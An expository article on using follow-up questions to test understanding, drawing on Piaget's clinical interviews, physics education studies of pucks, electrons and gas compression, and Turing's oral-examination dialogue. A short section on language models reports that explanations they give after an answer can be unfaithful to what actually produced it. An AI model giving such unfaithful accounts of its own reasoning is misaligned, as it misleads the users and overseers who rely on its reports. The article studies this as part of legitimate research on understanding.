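# Follow-up questioning as a test of understanding, from physics interviews to AI explanations

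## What follow-up questions are meant to find out

A follow-up question, or probe, is used after an answer to find out what the answer is based on. Examiners have long used such questions in oral examinations. Psychologists began using them in the 1920s to study how children think, and since the 1970s physicists who study teaching have used them to check whether students with correct answers understand the laws they cite. People can also put these questions to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models will explain nearly any answer they give if the user asks.

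An exchange from the University of Maryland shows why one question is often not enough. In *Investigating student understanding of quantum physics*, Wittmann, Steinberg and Redish interviewed thirteen students from a course taken mostly by electrical engineers about what happens when a wire joins the two leads of a battery. One student, whom they call David, explained that electrons must leave their atoms before they can flow, that they need enough energy to escape, and that once out they "move freely". This sounds like physics and could satisfy a listener hoping to hear about free electrons. But when the interviewer asked whether the wire contained any free electrons with no battery connected, David said he thought it did not.

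David's account is wrong. In a metal, some electrons are always free to move through the whole material, and the battery only sets them drifting in one direction. If he were right, a battery too weak to tear electrons loose would drive no current, but a real metal wire carries some current at any voltage, however small. A careful physicist might have suspected the misunderstanding from David's first answer, but his answer to the second question confirmed it. Seven of the thirteen students gave some version of his account, including students who had already finished that part of the course. The volunteers for these interviews usually ranked near the top of their class.

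### The clinical interview

The Maryland conversation was a clinical interview, a one-to-one conversation in which each question depends on the last answer and the interviewer aims to learn how the person thinks, not to teach or grade. In *An Interactional Analysis of Clinical Interviewing*, diSessa (2007) describes how these interviews go, drawing on many hours of talking with young adults about their intuitive physics. The interviewer presents a problem to solve or a situation to think about, encourages the interviewee to approach it in whatever terms feel natural, and then introduces variations. The interviewer may also present a rival interpretation as something a third party said and ask what the interviewee makes of it, which helps show how firmly the interviewee holds a view. Often the interviewer forms a guess during the conversation about what the interviewee is attending to, then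 picks either a new case that should draw the same response if the guess is right or a sharply different case.

All the while the interviewer almost always withholds judgment. Outright challenges are rare, and so is teaching, because a person who teaches becomes an authority, and people tend to give authorities the answers they seem to want. By diSessa's standard an interview in which that happens has failed. (Critics doubt that interviewers can avoid it, and also find the setting artificial; diSessa wrote the paper largely to answer them.)

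In *Understanding Student Thinking through Interviews*, Saul points out that the marker of a written examination can see the steps of a solution and perhaps some of the concepts behind them, while an interviewer can ask why the student chose those steps and how they interpreted the equations, or the question itself.

### From Piaget's children to college physics

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget brought the method into the study of thinking. According to the Centre Jean Piaget's page on *La représentation du monde chez l'enfant*, that book, published in French in 1926, was the first to present it in detail. Piaget wanted to know what children believe about the sun, the night, rain and dreams, and neither asking a set question nor simply watching them was enough. In *The Child's Conception of the World*, the English translation, Piaget (1929) gives the example of asking a child what makes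 the sun move. The question suggests that something else moves the sun, so a child who answers "the wind blows it" may until then have thought of the sun as a living thing that moves by itself. Watching children without asking them anything reveals too little. When a child who thinks nobody is listening asks a steamroller whether it has flattened all those big stones, an observer cannot tell whether the child is playing or really takes the machine for a person.

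Piaget borrowed his interview method from psychiatrists, who talk freely with a patient while steering towards topics where a delusion might surface. The interviewer lets the child talk but always has a hypothesis to check. Piaget thought learning to do this took at least a year of daily practice. He said that beginners either suggest to the child everything they hope to find, or look for nothing in particular and so find nothing.

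The interviewer has to work out which answers express a conviction and which the child has invented or taken from the question. Piaget distinguished five kinds of response. One way to tell them apart is the counter-suggestion, in which the interviewer puts a contrary idea to the child, often after a short interval, and sees whether the child keeps to the first answer.

| Response | What the child is doing | Effect of a counter-suggestion |
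|---|---|---|
| Answer at random | Saying whatever comes to mind, without interest | The answer collapses |
| Romancing | Inventing an answer for fun, without really believing it | The child invents all the harder |
| Suggested conviction | Following a hint in the question, or trying to please | The answer collapses |
| Liberated conviction | Working out an answer on the spot from ideas already held | The answer holds |
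| Spontaneous conviction | Stating a view formed before the interview | The answer holds |

Piaget discarded random and suggested answers and valued the two kinds of conviction. But counter-suggestion is less reliable than it looks in the table. Some children change their minds about everything so readily that a change means little. For them, Piaget advised probing around the suspect answer to see whether it connects with the child's other ideas, and repeating the question in as many forms as possible. Even this can't expose romancing, because the romancer resists contradiction and invents in such detail that the answer seems deeply rooted. Piaget's only remedy was to question many children and compare their answers, since they are unlikely to invent the same one. An elaborate answer that withstands pressure may therefore still be make-believe, and a single interview may not reveal it.

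One of Piaget's experiments shows a liberated conviction. The experimenter dropped a stone into a glass half full of water and asked why the level rose. All the children under nine said that the stone was heavy, and the rest of the experiment showed that they were considering only its weight and ignoring its volume. "Heavier things raise the water more" is a surface rule, which in this report means a plausible shortcut that gives the right answer in some cases but is not a law. It works for stones, because bigger stones are heavier, but it fails for a lead ball and an aluminium ball of the same size, which raise the water equally once they are under.

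College physics adopted the method almost by accident. McDermott (2010), in a history of her research group at the University of Washington, recalls that in 1973–74 she was a new faculty member who needed a research programme, and she suggested that a graduate student, David Trowbridge, try Piaget's tasks about motion on university students. Even poorly prepared students found the tasks easy, so Trowbridge designed harder ones. They settled on the individual demonstration interview, in which a student watches a simple physical event and answers a prepared sequence of questions. The interviewer adds other questions to clarify a reply or follow up on a remark.

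Piaget wanted to know what children believed, right or wrong, while the physicists wanted to know whether students could use physics to reach an answer the interviewers already knew. In a 1980 paper on velocity, Trowbridge and McDermott judged understanding by whether students could apply the concept to simple motions of real objects. McDermott (2001), in *Oersted Medal Lecture 2001*, describes "functional understanding" as the ability to use knowledge in situations unlike those in which the student acquired it. On a written test of this understanding, only about 15% of more than 1,000 introductory students correctly ranked the brightness of identical bulbs in three simple circuits, and the result was essentially the same before and after ordinary teaching. Such tests measure how common a difficulty is, while the group used interviews to find out what the difficulty consists of. In its interviews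 about two pucks on a table, some students gave what McDermott calls right answers for the wrong reasons.

### An oral examination for a machine

The idea of examining a machine this way is older than the physics interviews. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replied to Geoffrey Jefferson, who had said that no machine could equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it had felt. Turing observed that examiners already use the viva voce, or oral examination, to discover whether someone really understands a thing or has "learnt it parrot fashion", and he made up an example of such an examination.

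In Turing's invented dialogue, an examiner asks a witness who has written a sonnet beginning "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day" whether "a spring day" would do as well. The witness says it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which does scan, but the witness objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner replies that Christmas is a winter's day, and Mr Pickwick would surely not mind being compared to Christmas. The witness answers that "a winter's day" means a typical one.

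Each question is what physics interviewers would call a changed case. It alters one feature of the situation so that a good reason and a poor one lead to different replies. "A winter's day" fits the metre but has the wrong meaning, so a witness who knew only about scansion could not explain why it fails. The question about Christmas then tests the witness's new reason with an apparent exception.

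Turing concluded only that if a machine could keep answering like this, Jefferson would have to stop calling it "an easy contrivance", by which Turing meant something like a machine with a recording of a person reading a sonnet. That seems right, since a recording couldn't answer the question about Mr Pickwick. But the line is really Shakespeare's, and any good reader could defend "summer's" just as the witness does without having chosen the word. A sound defence therefore shows that the witness can give good reasons for the word, but leaves open whether those reasons are why it is in the line.

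### What counts as understanding

The physics interviews need a more exact idea of understanding than "not parrot fashion". A useful one comes from the philosopher Alison Hills, who analyses what it takes to understand why something is so. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* sets out the view, a person who understands why p is true, where q is the reason, has six abilities:

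1. to follow someone else's explanation of why p;
2. to explain it in their own words;
3. to conclude p from q;
4. to conclude p′ from q′, in a similar case;
5. to supply q when told p;
6. to supply q′ when told p′.

Hills allows that people have these abilities in degrees, and that some cases may call for further ones.

A physics example makes the letters concrete. Push down quickly on the piston of an insulated cylinder and the gas inside gets hotter (p). The reason (q) is that the push does work on the gas while no heat escapes. The principle behind it is the first law of thermodynamics,

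$$\Delta U = Q + W,$$

where ΔU is the change in the gas's internal energy, Q the heat that enters it and W the work done on it. Insulation makes Q zero and compression makes W positive, so U must rise. For an ideal gas U depends only on temperature, so the temperature rises too. In a similar case the gas pushes the piston outwards. Now W is negative (q′), and the gas cools (p′).

A student with a good memory can recite all of this and might appear to have abilities 2 and 5. Recall is not enough for abilities 4 and 6, the ones with primes, because the student must work out a case that nobody has supplied.

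Surface rules are harder to catch, because they do yield predictions about new cases. Loverude, Kautz and Heron asked university students about this kind of compression and found that few saw that the first law was relevant. Most relied instead on a misinterpretation of the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates pressure, volume and temperature. A shortcut such as "more pressure means hotter" resembles that law and correctly predicts the warming. But when the piston goes down, the pressure rises while the volume falls, and the gas law alone does not determine whether their product, and therefore the temperature, goes up or down. A new case tests understanding only if the principle and the shortcut give different predictions for it. In one such case, thin metal walls in a large tank of water replace the insulation, and the piston is pushed slowly. Heat then leaves as fast as work comes in,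 so the temperature stays the same although the pressure rises. The expansion case would not have exposed the shortcut, because there the pressure and the temperature both fall.

Principled understanding is the ability to state a principle and its conditions, derive the result from it and apply it correctly to changed cases. The conditions matter because, for example, the heat transfer Q is zero because of the insulation. A warrant question, such as "what guarantees that it gets hotter?", asks for whatever makes the conclusion follow necessarily from the facts.

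Philosophers dispute how far understanding consists in abilities. Sullivan, in *Understanding*, accepts that it involves abilities but argues that they are the kind found in ordinary knowledge of facts, not a practical skill. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports a more basic objection from Christoph Kelp, that a being that knew everything would surely understand everything, even if it was passive and never drew an inference. Defenders of the ability view can reply that knowing every fact would not amount to understanding. An interviewer doesn't have to settle this dispute, because the interview relies only on the weaker claim that, in the people interviewed, these abilities are good evidence of understanding and their absence is good evidence against it.

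### Two questions to keep apart

Turing's witness could defend a word without having chosen it for that reason. Similarly, someone answering a physics question could defend the answer with a principle they didn't use to reach it. Asking whether a speaker understands an answer therefore involves two questions: can the speaker reason from the principle, and did the speaker use it to reach this particular answer?

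Someone can understand a subject without having used that understanding to answer a question about it. Suppose a physics teacher is asked whether air gets hotter when a bicycle pump squeezes it. She may say yes at once because she remembers a hot pump. When asked why, she derives the answer correctly from the first law of thermodynamics. She understands the physics, but she didn't use it to arrive at her "yes".

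The reverse also happens. A student in an exam writes down ΔU = Q + W, sets Q to zero because the worked example did, and concludes that the gas warms. He did use the first law to reach that answer, but he cannot explain why he can drop Q, and he wrongly drops it again when the cylinder stands in a tank of water.

Saul's interviews on waves suggest that the first kind of gap is more than a thought experiment. Students saw a pulse on a string, with the equation

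$$y = A e^{-(x/b)^2}$$

for its shape at one instant, and had to sketch it after it had travelled some distance. On a written version about a third drew a smaller pulse, and most of those who gave a reason cited exponential decay. The exponent contains position, not time. It describes how the pulse tapers off along the string and implies nothing about shrinking. When Saul and Michael Wittmann interviewed students who had already covered waves, two of them asked whether to think in terms of waves or of the equation, and then gave a different answer for each: the same size for the wave, smaller for the equation. Both had the right physics available. Whether it would have produced their answer on a test presumably depended on which way of thinking the question happened to set off.

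### Language models and their explanations

A language model is a program that computes which word or piece of a word is likely to come next in a text. Developers fit its internal numbers, often many billions of them, to enormous collections of text, then train it further to give useful answers. To write a reply, the program picks a likely word or piece, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation on the longer text.

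Many current models write out reasoning before they answer. They compute the answer from text that includes this reasoning, so the reasoning can affect the answer, though it is not guaranteed to. An explanation that the user requests afterwards cannot have helped to produce the answer. The model generates it as a continuation of the conversation, and for a question about a gas in a cylinder, a textbook derivation is a likely continuation whether or not the model did anything like it to reach the answer.

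Researchers call an explanation faithful to the extent that it reports what actually produced the answer, and experiments have found unfaithful explanations of both kinds. An unfaithful explanation can still be good physics. If a model derives the warming from the first law, names the insulation as a condition and gets the water tank right, that is evidence that it can reason from the principle. We still don't know what produced its first "yes", just as we don't know what produced the teacher's.

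## Correct answers without the principle in the two-puck interviews

Between 1981 and 1984, researchers at the University of Washington interviewed students about the motion of two pucks on a table. Some students gave right answers for wrong reasons. McDermott recalls that Ron Lawson designed the task. In *Student understanding of the work-energy and impulse-momentum theorems*, Lawson and McDermott (1987) reported that most of the students could not relate the algebra they had learned in class to the simple motion in front of them. In the following years, the group gave the same comparison as a written question to nearly a thousand students, and then to graduate students and professors.

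In the interview, a student watches two dry-ice pucks, one brass and one plastic, slide across a glass table almost without friction. A stream of air pushes each puck from rest with the same constant force from a starting line to a finishing line. The brass puck is ten times as heavy, 3,000 grams to 300 according to McDermott and Shaffer's *Research in physics education* (2015). The student has to say whether the pucks have the same kinetic energy after they cross the finishing line, and whether they have the same momentum. The researchers counted an answer as correct only if the explanation was also correct.

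### What the theorems predict

Kinetic energy is ½mv² and momentum is mv, where m is a puck's mass and v its speed. If a constant force F pushes the puck along its line of motion and nothing else speeds it up or slows it down, two theorems fix how much of each quantity the puck gains:

$$F\,\Delta x = \Delta K \qquad\text{and}\qquad F\,\Delta t = \Delta p.$$

The work-energy theorem, on the left, equates the work done on the puck (force times distance) with its gain in kinetic energy K. The impulse-momentum theorem, on the right, equates the impulse (force times time) with its gain in momentum p. Both follow from Newton's second law, F = ma. If a puck accelerates steadily from rest, v² = 2aΔx, so ½mv² = maΔx = FΔx. Also, v = aΔt, so mv = maΔt = FΔt.

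The same force acts on both pucks over the same distance, so they finish with the same kinetic energy, whatever their masses. But the brass puck accelerates more slowly and spends longer between the lines, so the force acts on it for more time and it finishes with more momentum.

Suppose the force is 2 newtons, the lines are 1 metre apart and the masses are 1 kg and 4 kg. The light puck accelerates at 2 m/s² and crosses in 1 second. The heavy one accelerates at 0.5 m/s² and needs 2 seconds. If the force instead acts on each puck for 1 second, the light puck still crosses, but the heavy puck gets only a quarter of the way.

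| What is equal | Mass | Distance | Time | Final speed | Kinetic energy | Momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 1 kg | 1 m | 1 s | 2 m/s | 2 J | 2 kg m/s |
| Distance | 4 kg | 1 m | 2 s | 1 m/s | 2 J | 4 kg m/s |
| Time | 1 kg | 1 m | 1 s | 2 m/s | 2 J | 2 kg m/s |
| Time | 4 kg | 0.25 m | 1 s | 0.5 m/s | 0.5 J | 2 kg m/s |

A student who has forgotten both theorems can still reason that the heavy puck has more mass and the light one more speed, so the differences cancel and the answer is "equal". That answer is correct for kinetic energy when the force acts over equal distances and for momentum when it acts for equal times, but wrong for the other quantity in each case. The reasoning leaves out how much slower the heavy puck is. A puck with four times the mass has the same kinetic energy as the light one at half its speed, but the same momentum at a quarter of its speed.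 The speed ratio depends on whether the force acted over a fixed distance or for a fixed time, and the student's reasoning doesn't use that information.

The Washington students often used a slightly more elaborate version. They said that the momenta were equal because the light puck's speed made up for its small mass, but that the light puck had more kinetic energy because speed is squared in the formula and so counts for more. This reasoning gives two wrong answers over equal distances but two right ones over equal times, which matters for the examination results below.

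### One interview, question by question

McDermott (1997), in *Curriculum development and the assessment of student learning*, includes part of one interview. The interviewer began by asking what ideas the student had about the term "work", and the student defined it as force times distance. When the interviewer asked how that applied to what they had just seen, the student replied that you do a certain amount of work on the puck between the two green lines, and that beyond them it moves at constant velocity with no forces acting on it. So far the student is correct and is talking about the apparatus, not just the formula.

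Next the interviewer asked whether the work done on the two pucks was the same or different, and the student said it was the same. The interviewer then asked whether that helped the student decide about the kinetic energy or the momentum. The student said that "work equals the change in kinetic energy" and that a puck goes from zero kinetic energy to a certain amount. But the student added that because the velocities and masses were different, the kinetic energies "are not necessarily the same".

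By then the student had stated every premise of the argument: the pucks start with no kinetic energy, they receive equal work, and work equals the change in kinetic energy. The student only had to conclude that the pucks finish with equal kinetic energy, but instead seems to have gone back to ½mv², seen that both m and v differed, and decided that the result might differ too. That would be sensible for two arbitrary moving objects, but the student did not use the fact that these two received equal work, which settles the question.

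An interviewer who stopped one question earlier would have heard a correct definition, a correct application to the pucks and a correct comparison of the work. As McDermott notes, the student would have seemed to understand how work relates to the change in kinetic energy. Even the statement of the theorem in the last reply would probably have earned credit by itself. Only the second half of that reply showed that the student had not connected the theorem with the motion of the pucks.

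The interviewer also gave the student a lot of help, which makes the failure at the end more telling. The interviewer brought up work, so the student never had to decide which principle applied, and a guesser would answer "the same or different" correctly half the time. It is less clear how deep the failure went. A student who said "not necessarily the same" could have been one step short of the answer, or could have seen the theorem as a formula with no bearing on real pucks. The interviewer might have found out which by asking how much kinetic energy each puck would have after receiving 2 joules of work.

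### Results before and after help

The 28 students were volunteers from two introductory courses. Twelve were in the honours section of the course that uses calculus, and sixteen were in the course that uses only algebra. All of them had finished studying energy and momentum. The researchers did not expect many to analyse the motion correctly at first sight, so the interviewer gave more and more guidance as the conversation went on, and the group recorded results both before and after this help. O'Brien Pride, Vokos and McDermott (1998), in *The challenge of matching learning assessments to teaching goals*, give the percentages of correct answers with correct explanations:

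| | Honours, before help | Honours, after help | Algebra-based, before help | Algebra-based, after help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetic energy | 50% | 85% | 0% | 0% |
| Momentum | 25% | 65% | 0% | 5% |

The groups are small, so one honours student accounts for about eight percentage points, and the 5% in the last column must be a single person. The volunteers had higher final grades on average than their classes, so the classes as a whole would probably have done worse.

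The figures after help should be read differently from those before it. Clinical interviewers normally avoid teaching, but here the interviewer was in effect teaching by asking questions. The rise from 50% to 85% shows that many honours students could reach the answer when led through the steps, but not that they had understood the theorem all along. The results after help are more informative for the algebra-based students, who still could not connect the formulas with the pucks. Reminders made so little difference to them that forgetting which theorem to use can hardly be the whole explanation of their difficulty.

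The group gave the task in writing to 985 students in eleven sections of the calculus-based course, some regular and some honours, to find out how common the difficulty was. The students saw the demonstration and first had to compare the pucks' masses and accelerations, so that nobody would answer wrongly just from misreading what had happened. Only 15% compared the kinetic energies correctly with correct reasoning, and only 5% did so for the momenta. The results were essentially the same whether or not lectures had covered the material. The figures were 10% and 5% among about 270 students at another large research university, and 25% and 5% among 34 students at a smaller one. The low scores were therefore not limited to the volunteers or to Washington.

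Some of the written explanations also reached the right answer through wrong arguments. Some students said that the kinetic energies were equal because energy is conserved. But the pucks start at rest, so if their kinetic energy were conserved, they would never move. Others said that the energies were equal because the force was the same, without mentioning the distance. The same argument would imply equal energies in the equal-time case, but there the light puck has four times the energy of the heavy one in the example above.

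### The same examinations scored twice

A multiple-choice test led the researchers to measure how often this happened. In 1992, *The Physics Teacher* published results from the Mechanics Baseline Test, which includes two questions based on the puck comparisons. About 1,100 students in eight groups, at high schools and universities, averaged 30% on the kinetic energy question and 50% on the momentum question, much better than the Washington students had done. O'Brien Pride and colleagues gave the multiple-choice version to about 400 of their own students, but also required explanations. Scored on answer and reasoning together, the students got 10% and 5%. When the researchers rescored the same papers without the explanations, the results rose to 25% and 30%, close to or within the range of the published group averages, so the Washington students had looked worse largely because the researchers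 had also judged their reasoning.

The group also rescored examinations taken after a special tutorial on the two theorems. In the tutorial, groups of three or four students worked through the motion of the pucks on a worksheet and discussed invented dialogues that contained compensation arguments. The examination kept the pucks but applied the force to each for the same time instead of over the same distance. When the group took reasoning into account, 35% of 435 students compared the kinetic energies correctly and 50% the momenta. When it ignored reasoning, those figures rose to 65% and 80%.

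So nearly half of the students who gave the right answer about energy, and more than a third of those who were right about momentum, did not support it with correct reasoning. Some of them may have understood the physics but lost credit because they wrote no explanation. But many students on the original task had wrongly reasoned that speed compensates for mass in momentum and more than compensates for it in kinetic energy. Anyone who still reasoned this way would get both comparisons right over equal times.

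The researchers wrote another examination question to rule out that approach. Two carts stand on parallel frictionless tracks with a common finishing line. Cart A is heavier and starts further back. A constant force pushes it forward, and at the moment it passes cart B, an equal force starts to push B. They reach the finishing line together, with B moving faster. The force acts on A over a longer distance and for a longer time, so A finishes with more kinetic energy and more momentum.

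With the earlier force and masses, and B starting 1 metre from the line, B finishes at 2 m/s. To arrive at the same moment, A must pass B at 0.75 m/s, and it finishes at 1.25 m/s. A then has 3.125 J of kinetic energy and 5 kg m/s of momentum, while B has 2 J and 2 kg m/s. The answer "They compensate, so they are equal" is therefore wrong about both quantities. The idea that the faster cart must have more energy because speed is squared is also wrong.

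| Question | Students | Energy, with reasoning | Energy, answer only | Momentum, with reasoning | Momentum, answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal distances, multiple choice, before tutorial | about 400 | 10% | 25% | 5% | 30% |
| Equal times, after tutorial | 435 | 35% | 65% | 50% | 80% |
| Two carts, after tutorial | 320 | 30% | 45% | 45% | 55% |

Different students took the two examinations that followed the tutorial, but the scores with reasoning differ by only five points. The scores for answers alone fall by 20 points on energy and 25 on momentum when compensation no longer gives the right answer. The two groups seem to have understood about equally well, but more of the students who didn't understand got the equal-time question right. Some students still gave correct answers without correct reasoning on the cart question, perhaps because "the heavier one has more" is right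 about both quantities there.

It is harder to say how much the students learned from the tutorial, because the question had changed as well. The 435 had done no better than the rest of the 985 beforehand, so the improvement in correct answers with reasoning was large, from 15% to 35% on energy and from 5% to 50% on momentum. But many students compared the momenta by going back to F = ma and the definition of acceleration, which is easy when the times are equal. McDermott takes this as a sign that they had not grasped how general the impulse-momentum theorem is. That seems fair, but these students were still reasoning from a law, and an interviewer would want to distinguish them from the students who relied on compensation.

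Another university that was trying out the tutorial wrote its own examination question, which showed the same problem more clearly. The larger force acted on the heavier cart, and the carts covered the same distance in the same time. About 70% of the students compared the energies correctly and 75% the momenta. Many had correctly reasoned that the carts must finish at the same speed, so the heavier one has more of both. But only about 20% of the students used the work-energy theorem and 30% the impulse-momentum theorem to reach their correct answers, so the high scores are weak evidence that the students could have applied the theorems if the speeds had been different.

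### Graduate students and professors

The tutorial instructors, mostly graduate students, took the original equal-distance test before preparing to teach the material. Of 74 in their first year as instructors, 65% compared the kinetic energies correctly with a correct explanation, and 70% did so for the momenta. They were much more likely than the introductory students to refer to the theorems. They also relied more on algebra and often used one answer to work out the other. For example, if the kinetic energies are equal, the relation p² = 2mK shows that the heavier puck has more momentum.

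At two national workshops, 137 physics professors from other institutions took similar tests without seeing the demonstration. Across both workshops, 65% were right about kinetic energy and 60% about momentum, again with explanations required. In the workshop where the energy question came first, 80% of the 47 professors were right on each comparison. In the other, where momentum came first, 55% of the 90 professors were right about momentum and 60% about energy. McDermott attributes the difference mainly to the order of the questions. More of the professors recognised the link between work and kinetic energy than the link between impulse and momentum, so those who met the energy question first had an easier place to start. This is plausible, but the workshops also had different participants. Among the introductory students the order made no difference, presumably because few of them used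 one answer to find the other.

The professors' results are also a reason to be careful about what a failure means. Many of the third who failed probably knew the work-energy theorem well but did not think of using it, or made a slip in a quick written test without follow-up. An interviewer could have found out which. The tutorial instructors improved quickly. After working through the tutorial and teaching it, 19 out of 20 answered the two-cart question correctly with explanations, and the other gave correct answers but no explanation.

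More recent surveys have found the same difficulty, although they counted only the answers students chose. Brundage, Maries and Singh (2023), in *Using the Energy and Momentum Conceptual Survey to investigate progression*, compared introductory students with physics students in a later mechanics course at one American university. After instruction, 29% of 336 introductory students and 62% of 42 upper-level students said that two blocks of different mass, pulled by the same force over the same distance, have the same kinetic energy. The researchers asked a separate group of 26 upper-level students for their reasons. Those who thought the lighter block had more energy often pointed out that speed is squared. The researchers suggest that some of them may have confused a force acting over a given distance with one acting for a given time, which would give the lighter block more energy.

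The upper-level students' scores on the survey's 25 questions ranged from 29% to 95%, so the block question alone would be a poor guide to their knowledge of mechanics. The puck study has the same limitation, since it covers only two theorems and a few closely related motions.

Experienced physicists do not always foresee which wrong answers students will give. Doyle, Maries and Singh (2026), in *Exploring pedagogical content knowledge of physics teaching assistants*, asked 70 graduate students to predict the most common wrong answer to the block question. Sixty per cent chose "the lighter block has more kinetic energy", and 26% chose "the heavier block has more". Among 457 introductory students, the two errors were about equally common, at 26% and 25%, while 32% answered correctly. One graduate student suggested that those who chose the heavier block might not realise that the blocks accelerate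 differently. Such students would be comparing the masses as if the speeds were equal. A question that tested only for the idea that speed matters more than mass would not reveal their mistake.

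## Writing questions that separate a principle from a plausible guess

Interviewers usually prepare their main follow-up questions in advance, because good ones are hard to invent during a conversation. In *An Exploration of Prospective Teachers’ Learning of Clinical Interview Techniques*, Groth, Bergner and Burgess (2016) followed four student teachers who were learning to interview children about fractions and statistics. The student teachers found that coming up with probes on the spot was one of the hardest parts. According to earlier research reviewed in the paper, part of the difficulty comes from limited subject knowledge, since an interviewer has to see how two ideas connect before asking about the connection. But knowing the subject isn't enough to predict what other people will get wrong, as the graduate students' predictions about the block question showed.

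To prepare a question, the interviewer writes down the principle and its conditions, lists the surface rules that lead to the same answer, looks for a case where the principle and the surface rules disagree, and records what each one predicts before asking anyone. "Why does air heat up when you compress it quickly?" is a good question to practise on because anyone who has felt a bicycle pump get warm knows that it happens, but few students can give the right reason.

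### The principle and its conditions

Loverude, Kautz and Heron (2002), in *Student understanding of the first law of thermodynamics*, questioned students from first-year physics courses and a second-year course in thermal physics. *Development and validation of a conceptual multiple-choice survey instrument* (2024) describes one version of the task, in which students had to say what would happen to the temperature of one mole of an ideal gas in a cylindrical pump if someone quickly pressed the piston inward, and why. Most of them misread the ideal gas law instead of using the first law. Even when the researchers brought up energy and work, many students could not complete the analysis, and they often confused heat, temperature, work and internal energy. Some of the trouble seemed to come from mechanics, which fits the puck interviews, where many students could define work but not use it.

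The first law, ΔU = Q + W, guarantees the warming only if the piston does work on the gas faster than heat leaves it. A quick stroke can take the place of insulation because it leaves little time for heat to escape, as the University of Sydney's *Bicycle Pump* exercise points out. The extra internal energy must also raise the temperature. It does in an ideal gas, and air is very nearly ideal, but melting ice takes in energy and stays at 0 °C.

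It helps to work out the size of the effect as well as its direction. If no heat escapes, a small change in volume dV does work −P dV on the gas, and all of that work becomes internal energy. The internal energy of air near room temperature is close to (5/2)nRT, so

$$\tfrac{5}{2}\,nR\,dT = -P\,dV.$$

Replacing P with nRT/V and adding up the small steps gives

$$T\,V^{2/5} = \text{constant}.$$

Halving the volume therefore multiplies the temperature by 2^0.4, or about 1.32, which takes the air from 300 K (27 °C) to about 396 K (123 °C). The ideal gas law then gives a pressure about 2 × 1.32 = 2.64 times the original. This correct solution uses PV = nRT twice, so an interviewer should not treat every mention of the gas law as a mistake.

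The table compares this with the slow push in a metal-walled pump surrounded by water, here at 300 K.

| One mole of air, starting at 300 K | Final pressure | Final temperature | Work done on the air | Heat leaving the air |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume halved quickly, no heat loss | 2.6 times the original | 396 K | 2.0 kJ | 0 |
| Volume halved slowly in the water bath | 2 times the original | 300 K | 1.7 kJ | 1.7 kJ |

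In the water bath, the pressure doubles and the temperature does not change, so the shortcut "pressure rises, so temperature rises" does not always hold. In a colder bath, the temperature can fall while the pressure rises. If the air ends up at 270 K and half its original volume, it is 30 degrees colder than at the start but has 1.8 times its original pressure.

The gas law alone doesn't determine the temperature when the volume changes. The first law and the absence of heat loss determine it in the fast stroke, and the water determines it in the slow one.

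### The shortcuts and where they fail

The best source of surface rules is what students have said. In *Pushing for particulate level models of adiabatic and isothermal processes*, Hernández, Criswell and colleagues asked 30 advanced undergraduates and beginning graduate students in chemistry classes to imagine pushing a syringe's plunger from 60 to 20 mL as fast as possible, holding it there for about ten seconds, then pulling it back out and holding it again. The students had to graph the temperature and defend their graphs.

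Most students correctly predicted that the air in the syringe would warm up as the plunger went in. Their usual argument combined two gas laws: the volume falls, so by Boyle's law the pressure rises, and because the pressure rises, by Amontons's law the temperature rises too. But Boyle's law requires a constant temperature and Amontons's law a constant volume, and in the syringe neither is constant. Other students stopped after Boyle's law and concluded that the temperature would not change. One group noticed that Charles's law, which links a smaller volume with a lower temperature at constant pressure, seemed to predict cooling. They reached the right answer by deciding, in effect by guessing, that the change in pressure would matter more than the change in volume.

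Another student said that the molecules would "bang into each other more frequently" and that this would raise the temperature. Molecules do collide more often when they are closer together, but these collisions only transfer energy between them. The molecules also get closer together in the water bath, where the air gets no hotter. An interviewer might also expect students to guess that the piston heats the air by rubbing against the cylinder. Leinonen, Asikainen and Hirvonen (2012), in *University Students Explaining Adiabatic Compression of an Ideal Gas*, ruled out this answer by telling students to ignore friction. Of the 86 second-year university students in Finland who took their written test, only a few explained the warming correctly.

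With the list made, the interviewer can look for cases that divide it:

| Case | First law | "More pressure means hotter" | "Crowded molecules collide more" | "The piston rubs" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push in quickly | Hotter | Hotter | Hotter | Hotter |
| Push in slowly in a water bath | No change | Hotter | Hotter | Unclear |
| Push in quickly, then hold for ten minutes | Cools to room temperature | Stays hot | Stays hot | Cools to room temperature |
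| Pull out quickly | Cooler | Cooler | Cooler | Hotter |
| Let insulated gas spread into an empty chamber | No change | Cooler | Cooler | No change |

The original question can't tell these apart because all four columns have the same answer. The water bath question exposes the ideas about pressure and crowding, and the question about pulling the piston out exposes the one about friction, so an interviewer who expects all three should ask both questions. In the last row, the gas has no piston to push, so it does no work, and the insulation keeps heat out. An ideal gas therefore stays at the same temperature even though its pressure falls.

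Holding the piston in is an especially good case because several of Hernández and colleagues' students volunteered the mistake of expecting the temperature to stay up for as long as the piston stayed in. Once the piston stops, it does no more work on the air, while heat keeps leaking out through the plastic. If someone held it long enough, the air would return to room temperature at three times its original pressure.

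Writing the predictions down beforehand matters because replies are often vague enough to read either way. Someone asked about the water bath might say "a bit warmer, but not much". An interviewer who likes the student may hear that as nearly right, but a student using the pressure rule with a small allowance for slowness would say the same thing. The written prediction should include the reason as well as the answer, because there are only three possible answers (hotter, cooler or no change) and someone picking at random will be right a third of the time.

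### Asking what guarantees the result

Before introducing any new case, the interviewer can ask the warrant question, "What guarantees that the air gets hotter?" The term "warrant" comes from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who divided arguments into parts. The claim is the statement that needs support, the data are the facts offered to support it, and the warrant is whatever entitles a person to infer the claim from those facts. The backing is the grounds for trusting the warrant if someone challenges it.

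In the pump example, the claim is that the air gets hotter, and the data are that someone pushed the piston in and little heat escaped. The warrant is the first law, applied to a gas whose internal energy depends on its temperature. Its backing includes nineteenth-century experiments by James Joule and others, which showed that a given amount of work always produces the same amount of warming. Asking "Why?" could bring out any of these. A student who replies "because you pushed the piston" has reasonably answered with data, but hasn't said what connects pushing with heating. A student can also understand the pump without knowing about Joule, so "How do we know the first law is true?" tests something different.

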